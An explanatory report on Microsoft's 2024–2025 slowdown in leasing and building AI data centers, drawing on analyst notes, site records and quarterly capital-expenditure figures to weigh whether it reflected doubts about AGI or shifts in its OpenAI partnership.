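# Microsoft's 2025 data-center slowdown and its chief executive's doubts about artificial general intelligence

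## Background: how Microsoft buys computing power, and its partnership with OpenAI

Microsoft runs Azure, one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, and since 2019 it has been a major financial backer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its investment came with a license to OpenAI's models, so the two companies work with much the same technology. In 2025, though, they made very different commitments to computing power. That February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was dropping leases on US data centers (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). In the same weeks, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared milestones of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work a person can do. OpenAI spent the year signing contracts for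 far more computing power, mostly with other suppliers. The two companies may have expected different things from AI, or they may have expected much the same but had different costs, customers and risks.

### From empty land to a working data center

A data center's size is usually given as the electric power it can supply to its equipment, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). The research institute Epoch AI calculates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that one gigawatt is about the average power use of the city of Seattle. A single cabinet of current AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center.

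A developer first looks for land with a power supply, which can come from the grid, the developer's own plant (usually gas) or both. If Microsoft is going to own the site (a self-build), it can then go straight to construction. If it wants to lease, it usually first gives the landlord a preliminary agreement, such as a letter of intent or a "statement of qualification", which may not be binding. The binding lease comes later, and the space then counts as pre-leased capacity until the building is ready. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* describes Microsoft as having stopped turning many of its statements of qualification into leases, which is different from breaking a lease.

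Builders first prepare the ground and put up the shell (the walls and roof). They then install the electrical equipment and the cooling, which in an AI data center means liquid running through metal plates on the chips. The chips and the network go in last. When Epoch AI dates sites from satellite images, it assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and first use, and it estimates a later date if it can't see cooling or power equipment by then. A company can stop at almost any of these stages, and the later it stops, the more money it has already spent.

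Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of about half a year for buying chips in bulk, one to two years for building a data center, and two to three years for building a very large one or the power plant beside it. Among the actual sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data center, of about 300 megawatts, in an exceptionally short 122 days. By November 2026 the largest sites were going from empty land to first operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

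If a landlord needs about two years to deliver a building, a lease that Microsoft declined to sign in early 2025 would have added capacity in 2027 or later, and would have done almost nothing for customers who were short of computing power in 2025. This delay confused a lot of the coverage that year. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells estimates of data-center capacity to investors, also put the effect of the leasing slowdown at 2027 and beyond. Stopping work on a half-finished self-build affects capacity much sooner.

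### Who pays if the demand doesn't come

When Microsoft builds a data center itself, it pays for and keeps everything, so it is left with an empty building if customers don't turn up. But it also controls the pace, since it can hold land for years and wait until late in the process to buy chips, which are a large part of the cost. In July 2024 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that roughly half of the company's cloud and AI spending went to sites it expected to earn from for 15 years or more, and that the rest went mainly to servers, which it bought as demand appeared. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Q4 strong, Azure growth 29% and a bit light* reports her remarks, and CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2024* also quotes her calling the long-lived half "incredibly flexible".

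With pre-leased capacity, the landlord finances the building and Microsoft fills it with equipment. Until there is a binding lease, the landlord bears most of the risk, and may have bought land and arranged power on the basis of a letter. Once Microsoft signs, it takes on most of the risk, because it owes the rent whether or not it uses the space. At the end of June 2024, Microsoft's finance leases (which accountants treat much like purchases) had 12 years left on average, and leases that had not yet started had terms of up to 20 years. Some of its existing leases, however, let it leave within a year.

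The third way is to rent from a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave or Nebius that mainly rents out AI chips. The neocloud buys the chips as well. Microsoft owes payments for the length of the contract, and after that the neocloud is left with the aging chips. Big contracts in this market typically run for five years, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*. They also call renting from neoclouds the "worst option" for Microsoft, because Microsoft pays the supplier's profit margin and then has to resell the same computing power to its own customers.

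A company's mix of building and renting data centers can be a clue to how long it expects demand to last. A company confident about demand over the next 15 or 20 years has good reason to build, while one that sees plenty of demand now but is unsure about the 2030s might sensibly pay extra to rent.

### Capital expenditure and the fiscal calendar

Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Microsoft includes finance leases in its figure and leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. A finance lease enters the figure when it begins, which can be years after Microsoft signs it. In its annual report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft listed $108.4 billion of finance leases and $8.6 billion of operating leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun. Some would not start until fiscal 2030. A company that counts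 leases this way can therefore stop signing them and still report rising capital expenditure for some time.

One common test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's useful life. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, starting in July 2026. A 13-year lease covers most of a 15-year life but only about half of a 25-year one. According to CFO Dive, Hood said that more of the company's future leases would therefore be operating leases and not count as capital expenditure. This makes capital expenditure before and after the change not directly comparable.

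Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June and is named for the year it ends in, so fiscal 2025 began in July 2024. The company's slowdown in signing leases and building its own sites (from here on, the pause) began around then and became public in February 2025. Microsoft responded to the reports by repeating that it would spend over $80 billion on infrastructure "this FY". That fiscal year had only four months left, so Microsoft could keep its promise and still cut back heavily on leases for 2027.

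### The partnership from 2019 to 2024

Some Microsoft executives had doubts about OpenAI well before Microsoft invested in it. OpenAI made Azure its main cloud in 2016, and the next year it asked for a large expansion to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it", and Google got the work. Harry Shum, who led AI research at Microsoft, wrote in early 2018 that he had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI when he visited OpenAI. The technology news site GeekWire found these messages among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side picked the exhibits, so the record is partial, but the emails were written at the time of these events.

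By 2019 Microsoft's executives had become worried that Google was well ahead of them in training models. That July OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion, that Azure would become its exclusive cloud provider, and that the two would develop a computing platform meant to "scale to AGI". The announcement defined AGI as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and can master more fields than any one human. Microsoft didn't need to believe in AGI to want the deal, because Hood thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would gain mainly through Azure revenue.

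Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021, which it kept quiet until 2023, and another $10 billion in January 2023. With the last of these, Microsoft (2023) confirmed that Azure would run all of OpenAI's work, from research to products. This made OpenAI's appetite for computing power Microsoft's problem. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for each company, and so had to divert scarce computing power away from its own AI teams, as GeekWire reported from the courtroom. He also described the arrangement as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft had a taste of what that meant in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting its largest investor. (He was back within a week.)

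The sites that Microsoft put together for OpenAI show how fast the demands grew. The sizes here are SemiAnalysis's estimates, from the November 2025 article by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues:

- **Iowa.** The first major training cluster had about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and used about 19 megawatts, in two halls of one building. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 there.
- **Arizona.** Microsoft added to this one building by building from 2023 to 2025, with newer generations of chips each time, until it had about 130,000 chips in four buildings.
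- **Wisconsin.** The first "Fairwater" site has one building of about 300 megawatts for over 150,000 chips, of the same generation as the newest ones in Arizona, and a smaller one for storage and ordinary processors. The plans for the whole campus come to more than 2 gigawatts.

A single building on the Wisconsin campus would have around 16 times the power of the Iowa cluster, and the finished campus around 100 times. The project was also late, with the first phase still not running in November 2025, more than two years after Microsoft broke ground. Azure's exclusive position with OpenAI lasted through the end of 2024. In January 2025, Microsoft instead got the right to be offered OpenAI's new computing business before other providers.

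### The expansion of 2023 and early 2024

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Microsoft reacted before any other hyperscaler (a company running cloud computing at the largest scale, such as Amazon or Google). Patel and colleagues estimate that Microsoft took more than 60 percent of all newly leased data-center capacity from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024. By June 2024 it had more pre-leased capacity than the four other major hyperscalers combined. About 5 gigawatts of the capacity it had signed for was under binding contracts, with start dates from 2025 to 2028. It also had letters of intent out across the market and was talking to nearly every supplier. It was buying tens of thousands of acres for its own sites and contracting for billions of dollars of computing power from CoreWeave and Oracle.

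In their November 2025 article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use the 60 percent figure for Microsoft's share of all pre-leased capacity at the peak, which is a running total, rather than for its share of new leases. Both versions of the figure come from a private model that outsiders can't check, but Microsoft's own accounts also show rapid expansion. The finance leases that began in fiscal 2024 were worth $11.6 billion, up from $3.1 billion the year before. Microsoft's land holdings grew by 44 percent in the same year and its construction commitments tripled to more than $35 billion, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*.

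A company that has asked nearly every landlord for space will turn some of it down, whatever it thinks about AI, so some dropped letters are to be expected. But SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft completely stopped new leasing from mid-2024, which is harder to explain that way.

### Why forecasters watch the spending

People who try to forecast AI follow these purchases closely. Growth in computing power has driven much of the progress since 2020, and an executive has more to lose by being wrong when committing billions of dollars than when giving an interview. The argument is that if the people who know the technology best thought AGI was close, they would buy every chip and building they could get, so a company that holds back must have doubts.

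Even someone quite optimistic about AI could choose to increase investment gradually. In GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI mentions, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, and nobody is close to spending that. Epoch AI's explanation is that the returns are very uncertain and overestimating them would be ruinous, so investors do better to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the returns before going further.

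Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the pause to "a lack of belief in AI", but their article also gives other explanations. Microsoft was slow to build. OpenAI would have grown to nearly half of Azure's revenue within a few years, making Azure heavily dependent on one customer, and the returns on OpenAI's business were lower than Azure was used to. Any of these could have led Microsoft to pause even if its executives were sure that AGI was coming. Heavy spending doesn't necessarily show faith in AGI either, since a company with little faith in it may still spend heavily if customers are waiting or if someone else will bear most of the loss.

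## What analysts and local records showed about the slowdown

When reports of the pause came out in February 2025, Microsoft didn't say which leases it had dropped or where it had slowed construction. Most of what outsiders know comes from analysts who questioned landlords and suppliers or photographed building sites, and from local records in a few places where Microsoft owns land. The analysts' totals range from about 200 megawatts to more than 3.5 gigawatts, mainly because they counted different things.

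### TD Cowen's notes of February and March 2025

TD Cowen relied on channel checks, asking suppliers, landlords and customers what Microsoft was doing. On February 21, 2025, Michael Elias and two colleagues wrote that Microsoft had canceled US leases totaling "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two private data-center operators. They also wrote that it was turning fewer statements of qualification into leases and had moved a considerable part of its international spending to the US. Nearly 100 percent of such statements normally become leases, according to the passages of the note in Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases*, so even a modest drop was unusual. Meta had used the same tactic earlier when it wanted to cut capital spending. As eWeek's *Microsoft Cancels Some AI Data Center Leases Reportedly, Despite $80B Pledge* also mentions, the analysts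 didn't make clear whether Microsoft had delayed these leases or given up on them.

The analysts had also heard in earlier rounds of checks that Microsoft had walked away from several deals of over 100 megawatts each during negotiations, let letters of intent for more than a gigawatt expire, and given up at least five parcels of land in major markets. Most headlines were about the canceled leases, which were small by comparison. But Microsoft had already signed those leases, while the letters of intent may not have been binding.

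TD Cowen's explanation changed over the weekend. On Friday, the analysts' "initial reaction" was that Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed. They stressed that this was only their interpretation and that they had learned less about the reasons from their checks than they would have liked. On Monday, Vlastelica and Purnell reported, the analysts wrote that the pullback reflected OpenAI's shift toward other suppliers, including Oracle. They called the overall effect on demand for leased data centers "net neutral". By then, shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy, which sell electrical equipment, had fallen on the news.

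The two explanations fit together well. TechRadar quotes the analysts as arguing that Microsoft leased so much in 2023 and early 2024 because its forecast included extra work for OpenAI. Without that work, some of the capacity was surplus, particularly at sites that wouldn't suit ordinary cloud customers. So Microsoft could have had too much space while demand for AI computing was as strong as ever and OpenAI's share of it went to other companies' data centers.

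On March 26 TD Cowen published a much larger figure, reporting that Microsoft had abandoned projects totaling about 2 gigawatts in the US and Europe over the previous six months (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). An earlier version of the same Reuters story adds that this included deferrals and cancellations of existing leases in both regions over the preceding month (Babu, 2025). The analysts still described an oversupply relative to Microsoft's "current demand forecast", and they now gave Microsoft's decision not to support additional training work for OpenAI as the main cause.

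In February the analysts described OpenAI as moving to other suppliers, but in March they described Microsoft as declining the work. Channel checks aren't a good way to tell these apart, because a landlord knows that a letter of intent has expired but usually has to guess why. The contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI are better evidence of the reason.

Other companies quickly took some of the space. According to Babu and Lamba, Google took it abroad and Meta took it in the US, whereas the trade publication DCD (2025) reported that Meta took some in Europe. SemiAnalysis later added Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. If a general collapse in demand had caused the pause, landlords would have struggled to find new tenants this fast.

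Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities wrote after the February note that the cancellations looked like "business as usual", since a company spending $80 billion a year can be expected to move in and out of leases, many of which Microsoft had never signed. This is quite convincing for the February cancellations, because 200 megawatts is only about 4 percent of the 5 gigawatts that Microsoft had under binding contracts. It is less convincing for the 2 gigawatts dropped in six months, and DCD was unsure whether Klein's view still held after the March note.

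The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft had moved away from some of its agreements with CoreWeave, its largest neocloud supplier at the time. CoreWeave replied that it had seen no contract cancellations. Both could be true if the agreements hadn't yet become contracts.

TD Cowen's totals are hard to assess because its sources are anonymous and nobody else can repeat its checks. The totals may also count some capacity more than once. A company that wants 300 megawatts in one region may approach three landlords, and if it changes its mind, all three can truthfully report that they lost a 300-megawatt tenant. Microsoft had been talking to nearly every supplier in mid-2024, so this could have inflated the total a good deal. Microsoft didn't deny the reports, though. It declined to comment on the February note, said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some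 areas, and repeated its spending target. DCD noticed that Microsoft gave the same word-for-word answer in March.

### What Microsoft confirmed, and what has happened at the sites since

Two weeks after the March note, Noelle Walsh, the president of Microsoft's cloud operations, confirmed part of the story, writing on LinkedIn that "we are slowing or pausing some early-stage projects." She presented this as a normal adjustment to the largest infrastructure expansion in the company's history. *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the company named its sites in Licking County, Ohio, but not the other projects it had slowed.

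Microsoft had announced its $1 billion plan for three Ohio sites, in New Albany, Heath and Hebron, only the previous October. New Albany was the furthest along, and a contractor had started clearing land there for a $420 million data center that Microsoft meant to finish in 2027. The other two sites didn't have contractors yet, and Microsoft said it would make them available for farming. It kept all three properties and still paid for the road and utility upgrades it had promised. ENR's *Microsoft Hits Pause Button on $1B in Data Centers in Ohio* reports these details and quotes Tim Bubb, a county commissioner, who called the company's explanation "vague". As he understood it, Microsoft was reconsidering the market and wasn't ready to spend money on new buildings.

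The pause may also have had a local cause. The electric utility AEP Ohio had asked the state regulator to approve a special tariff for data centers, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Microsoft Pulls Away from Data Center Plans in Ohio* (2025) links the pause to the proposal. But the association was fighting the tariff, so it had an interest in making that connection.

Microsoft posts construction updates for each site, which make it possible to compare the pause with what the company had planned before:

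- **New Albany.** Work on the ground never really stopped. In the summer of 2025, a few months after Microsoft said it wasn't going ahead, crews were preparing the base for the buildings. They had finished the early work by October 2026, according to Microsoft's *New Albany datacenter construction update* (2026), but Microsoft had given no date for the buildings themselves. The original plan was to finish in 2027.
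- **Heath.** Before the pause Microsoft planned five buildings, with work starting in the summer of 2025 and the first building ready in early 2028, as DCD reported. Site preparation started in early 2026 instead, roughly half a year late. In March 2026 there was still no timeline for putting up buildings, according to Microsoft's *Heath datacenter construction updates* (2026).
- **Hebron.** Microsoft had planned six buildings here and hadn't expected to start until 2026. Microsoft's *Hebron datacenter construction update* (2026) shows site preparation starting early that year, with the buildings to follow once it was complete.

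The pause had no visible effect on the start date at Hebron. Local officials were disappointed in April 2025, but Microsoft hadn't planned to do anything there for most of a year anyway. New Albany has the clearest delay of the three sites, even though it was the most advanced.

In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Microsoft kept building the first phase of its campus, on which it had promised to spend $3.3 billion, and paused only the early work on about 900 acres set aside for later phases. It disclosed the pause around the end of 2024, saying it was considering the project's scope and "recent changes in technology" that might affect the design. Work restarted but had stopped again by April 2025. This time Microsoft gave no reason, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again*. The pause didn't break Microsoft's 2023 agreement with the village, which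 gave it until July 2030 to begin a second phase.

The Wisconsin pause is probably better evidence of a change of plan than the Ohio one. Microsoft had already spent $262 million on construction there, including nearly $40 million on concrete, TechRadar reported, citing Bloomberg. TD Cowen's earlier channel checks had also indicated that the paused data center was for OpenAI. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that the transmission lines couldn't deliver full power for the expansion until at least mid-2027, so Microsoft may not have lost much by waiting.

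The Mount Pleasant campus has grown since then. Microsoft started bringing equipment online in the first data center in April 2026, and the building was fully operational by June, according to *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026). A second one is under construction next door and should be complete in 2028. In January 2026, the village board approved site plans for up to 15 more over the next decade. In October, Microsoft replaced nine of the planned buildings with seven larger ones, raising the total floor space from 5.2 million to 5.8 million square feet, according to *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026). The company said the new layout would let it build faster.

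Bloomberg also reported in April 2025 that Microsoft had ended talks or delayed development in Indonesia, the UK, Australia, Illinois and North Dakota. In the UK, it had turned down a lease near Cambridge, at a site the landlord was advertising for advanced Nvidia chips. It had paused parts of a campus outside Jakarta. In North Dakota, the talks had gone on so long that Microsoft lost its exclusive claim to the site.

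Construction in Catawba County, North Carolina, provides a more independent check on the timing. Aterio, which tracks construction by satellite, saw little movement at three Microsoft campuses there for about seven months, then new activity at all three in January and February 2026. Construction Owners' *Microsoft Data Center Construction Restarts in North Carolina* (2026) reports that Aterio thought this looked like a coordinated restart. Zhao's *Microsoft restarts $1B data center in Catawba County* reports that crews returned to four campuses after about ten months, and cites county permits from the preceding November and December for construction worth about $909 million. The two accounts disagree about the length of the pause, but the restart came at nearly the same time as the site work in Heath and Hebron. If local power or permit problems had caused all the delays, it would be odd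 for the delays to end together in two states.

Microsoft could return to these sites because it owned them, but not to leased space that Google or Meta had since taken.

### SemiAnalysis's correction and its larger estimates

On April 28, 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that investors were focusing on the wrong number. The 2 gigawatts in the headlines were non-binding letters of intent, they wrote, and Microsoft still had its binding leases for about 5 gigawatts. They also thought the 2-gigawatt figure was too low, and that Microsoft had walked away from "significantly more" in non-binding deals over the previous two quarters.

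The analysts considered another change more important because it would affect customers sooner. Microsoft had frozen about 1.5 gigawatts of self-build projects due to open in 2025 and 2026, equal to the capacity of five buildings the size of the first one at Mount Pleasant. Their photographs of several US sites showed some progress on the ground but no work on the shells, and they reported that Microsoft had delayed or canceled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. According to their research, the sites already had power and all the necessary approvals, so the analysts concluded that Microsoft was slowing down on purpose.

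Microsoft's updates from New Albany describe the same pattern, in which crews prepared the ground but put up no buildings. New Albany was due in 2027, so it isn't part of the 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's correction seems slightly too strong on the leases, however. TD Cowen had reported that Microsoft canceled or deferred some leases it had already signed, and Patel and colleagues themselves mention a few lease cancellations. Some of the 2 gigawatts was therefore binding, though probably only a small part.

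In November 2025 SemiAnalysis published a larger estimate, by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, that Microsoft had paused over 3.5 gigawatts of capacity it would otherwise have built by 2028. They showed pictures of frozen sites totaling about 950 megawatts and wrote that there were others in Virginia, Georgia, Arizona and abroad. Microsoft had dropped letters of intent in places including Phoenix, Chicago, the UK, the Nordic countries, Australia, Japan, India and Latin America. Its share of the space hyperscalers had pre-leased fell from over 60 percent at its peak to under 25 percent, partly because other companies were leasing much more than before.

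The same month, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, put its forecasts to Nadella in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Before the pause, Patel said, SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to reach 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028, and it now expected about 9.5, a reduction of 21 to 27 percent. Under the new forecast, Microsoft would still grow, but more slowly than SemiAnalysis had thought. Patel described the difference as 3.5 gigawatts, the top of the range his numbers allow.

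Nadella didn't dispute the figure. He told Patel "you're rightfully pointing out the pause" and asked whether he would want to "overbuild three and a half in 2027", then gave reasons for building differently. This is the closest Microsoft has come in public to confirming the scale of the pause. But he was responding to an interviewer's estimate in conversation, and he may not have wanted to argue about it.

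| What is counted | Size | Binding? | Years affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US leases canceled (TD Cowen, February 2025) | About 0.2 GW | Yes | Not given |
| Projects dropped or deferred in the US and Europe (TD Cowen, March 2025) | About 2 GW | Mostly not | 2027 onward |
| Leases that Microsoft kept (SemiAnalysis, April 2025) | About 5 GW | Yes | 2025 to 2028 |
| Self-build sites frozen (SemiAnalysis, April 2025) | 1.5 GW | No lease, since Microsoft owns the sites | 2025 and 2026 |
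| All capacity paused (SemiAnalysis, November 2025) | Over 3.5 GW | No public breakdown | Up to 2028 |
| Fall in forecast capacity, from 12–13 GW to about 9.5 GW (SemiAnalysis, November 2025) | 2.5 to 3.5 GW | Forecast only | By 2028 |

Adding these figures up would be a mistake, because the 1.5 gigawatts of self-build is almost certainly part of the 3.5 gigawatts. The fall in the forecast is probably the same 3.5 gigawatts measured another way, and that total may also include some of the letters of intent. The canceled leases, dropped projects, frozen sites and November total add up to about 7.2 gigawatts, roughly twice SemiAnalysis's estimate of everything Microsoft paused.

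SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest. Its free articles advertise the data-center model it sells, and only clients can see the site-by-site numbers behind the 3.5 gigawatts. It gains from being early and from showing that Wall Street analysts were wrong (the April article accuses one of "amateur confusion"). The photographs are its strongest evidence because anyone can see whether a building has gone up, although they can't show why work stopped. The figure of 12 to 13 gigawatts is the weakest because it is an estimate of what Microsoft would have built if it hadn't changed its mind, which even a client with the full model can't check.

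### When the pause began

Microsoft seems to have slowed down in two steps. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say it stopped signing new leases around July 2024. This fits TD Cowen's description of Microsoft as the most active tenant in the market in 2023 and the first half of 2024. Letters of intent that Microsoft had already sent then expired over the following months, which would explain why TD Cowen was still finding dropped projects in early 2025.

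Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) dates the slowdown later, to late 2024. Several people who worked with Amy Hood told Bloomberg that she "stomped the brakes" then because she doubted the company's internal projections and thought spending might get out of hand. The Ohio records suggest that this date is compatible with an earlier leasing freeze. Microsoft announced the Licking County sites in late October 2024, and its contractor began clearing land in New Albany at about the same time. Microsoft was therefore still starting new sites of its own a few months after the leasing freeze began, and it disclosed the pause at Mount Pleasant only around the end of December. Hood's decision probably extended the slowdown from leases to construction.

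Some investors already knew that Microsoft was leaving leasing contracts when TD Cowen's note made the news. SemiAnalysis had told its clients two months earlier, on December 17, 2024.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable AI model alarmed technology investors in January 2025, can't have caused Microsoft's leasing freeze, which began half a year earlier. A lot of the coverage that year connected DeepSeek with the pause, and it could have prolonged it, since the Ohio decision and the second stop at Mount Pleasant both came later. The same is true of the new agreement with OpenAI, which the two companies announced on January 21, 2025, although Microsoft may well have known months earlier that OpenAI wanted other suppliers.

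Nadella's skeptical remarks about AGI also came after the decision. Microsoft had stopped signing new leases more than seven months before the interview, which appeared in the same week as TD Cowen's first note. Gizmodo presented the two together as signs that Microsoft was losing enthusiasm for AI. Nadella may have held these doubts all along, but he could also have been defending a choice the company had made for other reasons.

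The pause ended less clearly than it began. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, by November 2025 Microsoft was looking for capacity almost anywhere it could find it, including leases, its own sites, remote locations and neoclouds. Construction in North Carolina and Ohio picked up a few months later. In November 2026 Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its arrangements with neoclouds, some of which had delivered capacity late, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries*.

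## What Microsoft's accounts show about spending and shortages

The pause is hard to find in Microsoft's reported spending. Although the company dropped or froze many future sites, its capital expenditure reached record levels, more than doubling between the summer of 2024, when it stopped signing new leases, and the summer of 2026. For nearly all of that time, its executives told investors that they couldn't supply all the computing power customers wanted.

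### Capital expenditure by quarter

On each earnings call, Hood gives total capital spending and a rough split between short-lived and long-lived assets. Short-lived assets are mostly chips and servers, which Microsoft writes off over about six years. Long-lived assets are mostly land and data centers, including finance leases.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Short-lived share | Long-lived share |
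|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | $20.0 billion | About half | About half |
| October–December 2024 | $22.6 billion | Less than half | More than half |
| January–March 2025 | $21.4 billion | About half | About half |
| April–June 2025 | $24.2 billion | Less than half | More than half |
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | About half | About half |
| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion | Two thirds | One third |
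| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion | Two thirds | One third |
| April–June 2026 | $41 billion | Two thirds | One third |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | Three quarters | One quarter |

(In the first three rows, the shares are of cloud and AI spending only.)

Spending dipped in January to March 2025, the quarter when TD Cowen published its notes. Microsoft attributed this to when landlords delivered leased data centers, and the evidence supports that explanation fairly well. The cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment, which excludes new finance leases, rose from $15.8 billion to $16.7 billion that quarter. Leases starting that winter would also mostly have been signed well before mid-2024. A bigger dip came a year later, when Microsoft was looking for capacity almost anywhere.

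Microsoft spent $88.2 billion over the four quarters of fiscal 2025, more than the $80 billion it had planned, although the total also includes things like offices. It had spent $42.6 billion of that by the end of December 2024. On its January call, Microsoft told investors to expect spending in each of the next two quarters to be about the same as in the quarter just ended, which would have brought the year's total to $87.8 billion. The actual total was slightly higher, so the pause did not noticeably reduce that year's spending.

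Microsoft's plans for fiscal 2026 are better evidence of whether it was pulling back. On the same January call, three weeks before TD Cowen's first note, Hood said that spending would grow more slowly that year and shift back toward short-lived assets, and she repeated this in April. A company that had stopped signing leases and was freezing building sites would plan this way. But by October, Microsoft (2025) expected spending to grow faster than in fiscal 2025, because demand was rising and it was buying more chips. Fiscal 2026 spending rose 65 percent to about $145 billion, after growing 58 percent the year before.

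The pause may also show in the split between spending on chips and spending on buildings. Microsoft spent roughly $45 billion on long-lived assets in fiscal 2025 and about $48 billion in the four quarters to September 2026, while its total spending grew by about 75%. Almost all of the increase therefore went on chips and servers. New finance leases fell from $11.1 billion in July to September 2025 to between $4.7 billion and $6.7 billion in each of the next three quarters. If Microsoft signed few leases in late 2024 and landlords take about two years to deliver, new finance leases should drop in 2026.

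This is weak evidence, though. One large site can change a quarter's lease figure by billions. Microsoft said in April 2026 that its payments on operating leases were rising, so some of its leasing may simply have moved to those leases, which capital expenditure excludes. Chips and memory had also become more expensive, which increases the share of spending that goes to short-lived assets even if Microsoft buys the same number.

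A lease that Microsoft decided not to sign doesn't appear in its accounts. A lapsed letter of intent costs nothing, and a frozen site adds no further spending. Spending in 2026 might have been even higher if Microsoft had gone ahead with all its plans, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

The accounts don't give reasons either, but analysts can ask for them on the calls. In April 2025 Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked about the dropped data-center commitments and Nadella's earlier comments on oversupply. Nadella replied that Microsoft had been adjusting its mix of building and leasing for 10 to 15 years, and that investors now paid more attention to it. He said he didn't want one big data center in a single region when customers were all over the world, and that the type of computing AI needed was changing. He didn't say how likely he thought an oversupply was. His reasons are plausible,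 but general enough to fit almost any change of plan.

### How spending can rise while a company drops future sites

Chips go into a data center last, and they can cost several times as much as the building. As an invented example, suppose a company puts up buildings that each cost $1 billion and take two years to build, and the chips to fill each one cost $3 billion. For simplicity, assume the company pays for each building in the year it starts construction. It starts eight buildings in year 1, then becomes cautious and starts only four a year.

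| Year | Buildings started | Buildings finished and filled | Cost of buildings | Cost of chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | $8 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | $4 billion | $18 billion | $22 billion |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | $4 billion | $24 billion | $28 billion |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | $4 billion | $12 billion | $16 billion |

In year 2 the company halves its new construction, but its total spending still rises by 10 percent because it has to fill six buildings it started earlier. Spending rises again in year 3, by which time chips have gone from 60 percent of the total to about 86 percent. Someone watching only the totals would think the company was becoming more confident. The total doesn't fall until year 4, when the first of the smaller batches of buildings is ready for chips.

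Microsoft's spending looks like the first three years of this example, but it hasn't fallen as it does in the example. One reason is that Microsoft cut back by less than half during the pause and was looking for new sites again by late 2025. Some of its chip spending also replaces old servers in existing buildings, so it doesn't depend on new ones. Higher prices explain the rest of the difference.

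Hood has described this order of spending as protection against a bust. In July 2026 Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how Microsoft would cope if the industry had built too much. She answered that chips are the largest part of the cost and have fairly short lead times, so if demand changes "you just slow down" those purchases (Microsoft, 2026). She had argued earlier that the risk on chips is limited because they last about as long as the customer contracts they serve, and said she was very confident that Microsoft would use the buildings over 15 to 20 years.

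In 2024 and 2025 Microsoft kept buying chips but cut back on future buildings and leases. If executives had doubted demand in 2025, chips would have been the obvious thing to cut. The pattern fits doubts about demand in 2027 and later, or about whether OpenAI would still be the customer by then.

### The shortage that followed

When the pause became public, Microsoft expected the shortage to end soon. In January 2025 Hood had said that supply would be roughly in line with near-term demand by the end of June. In April she said that demand was growing a bit faster than Microsoft could open data centers, so some AI capacity would stay short after June. In July she hoped the shortage would ease by December. In October she said, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," and now expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026.

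Hood gave no end date for the shortage in January 2026. In April she expected it to last at least through the end of the year, and in July she called the gap between demand and supply "relatively extreme". Demand still exceeded supply in October 2026, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026), so her first estimate was wrong by well over a year.

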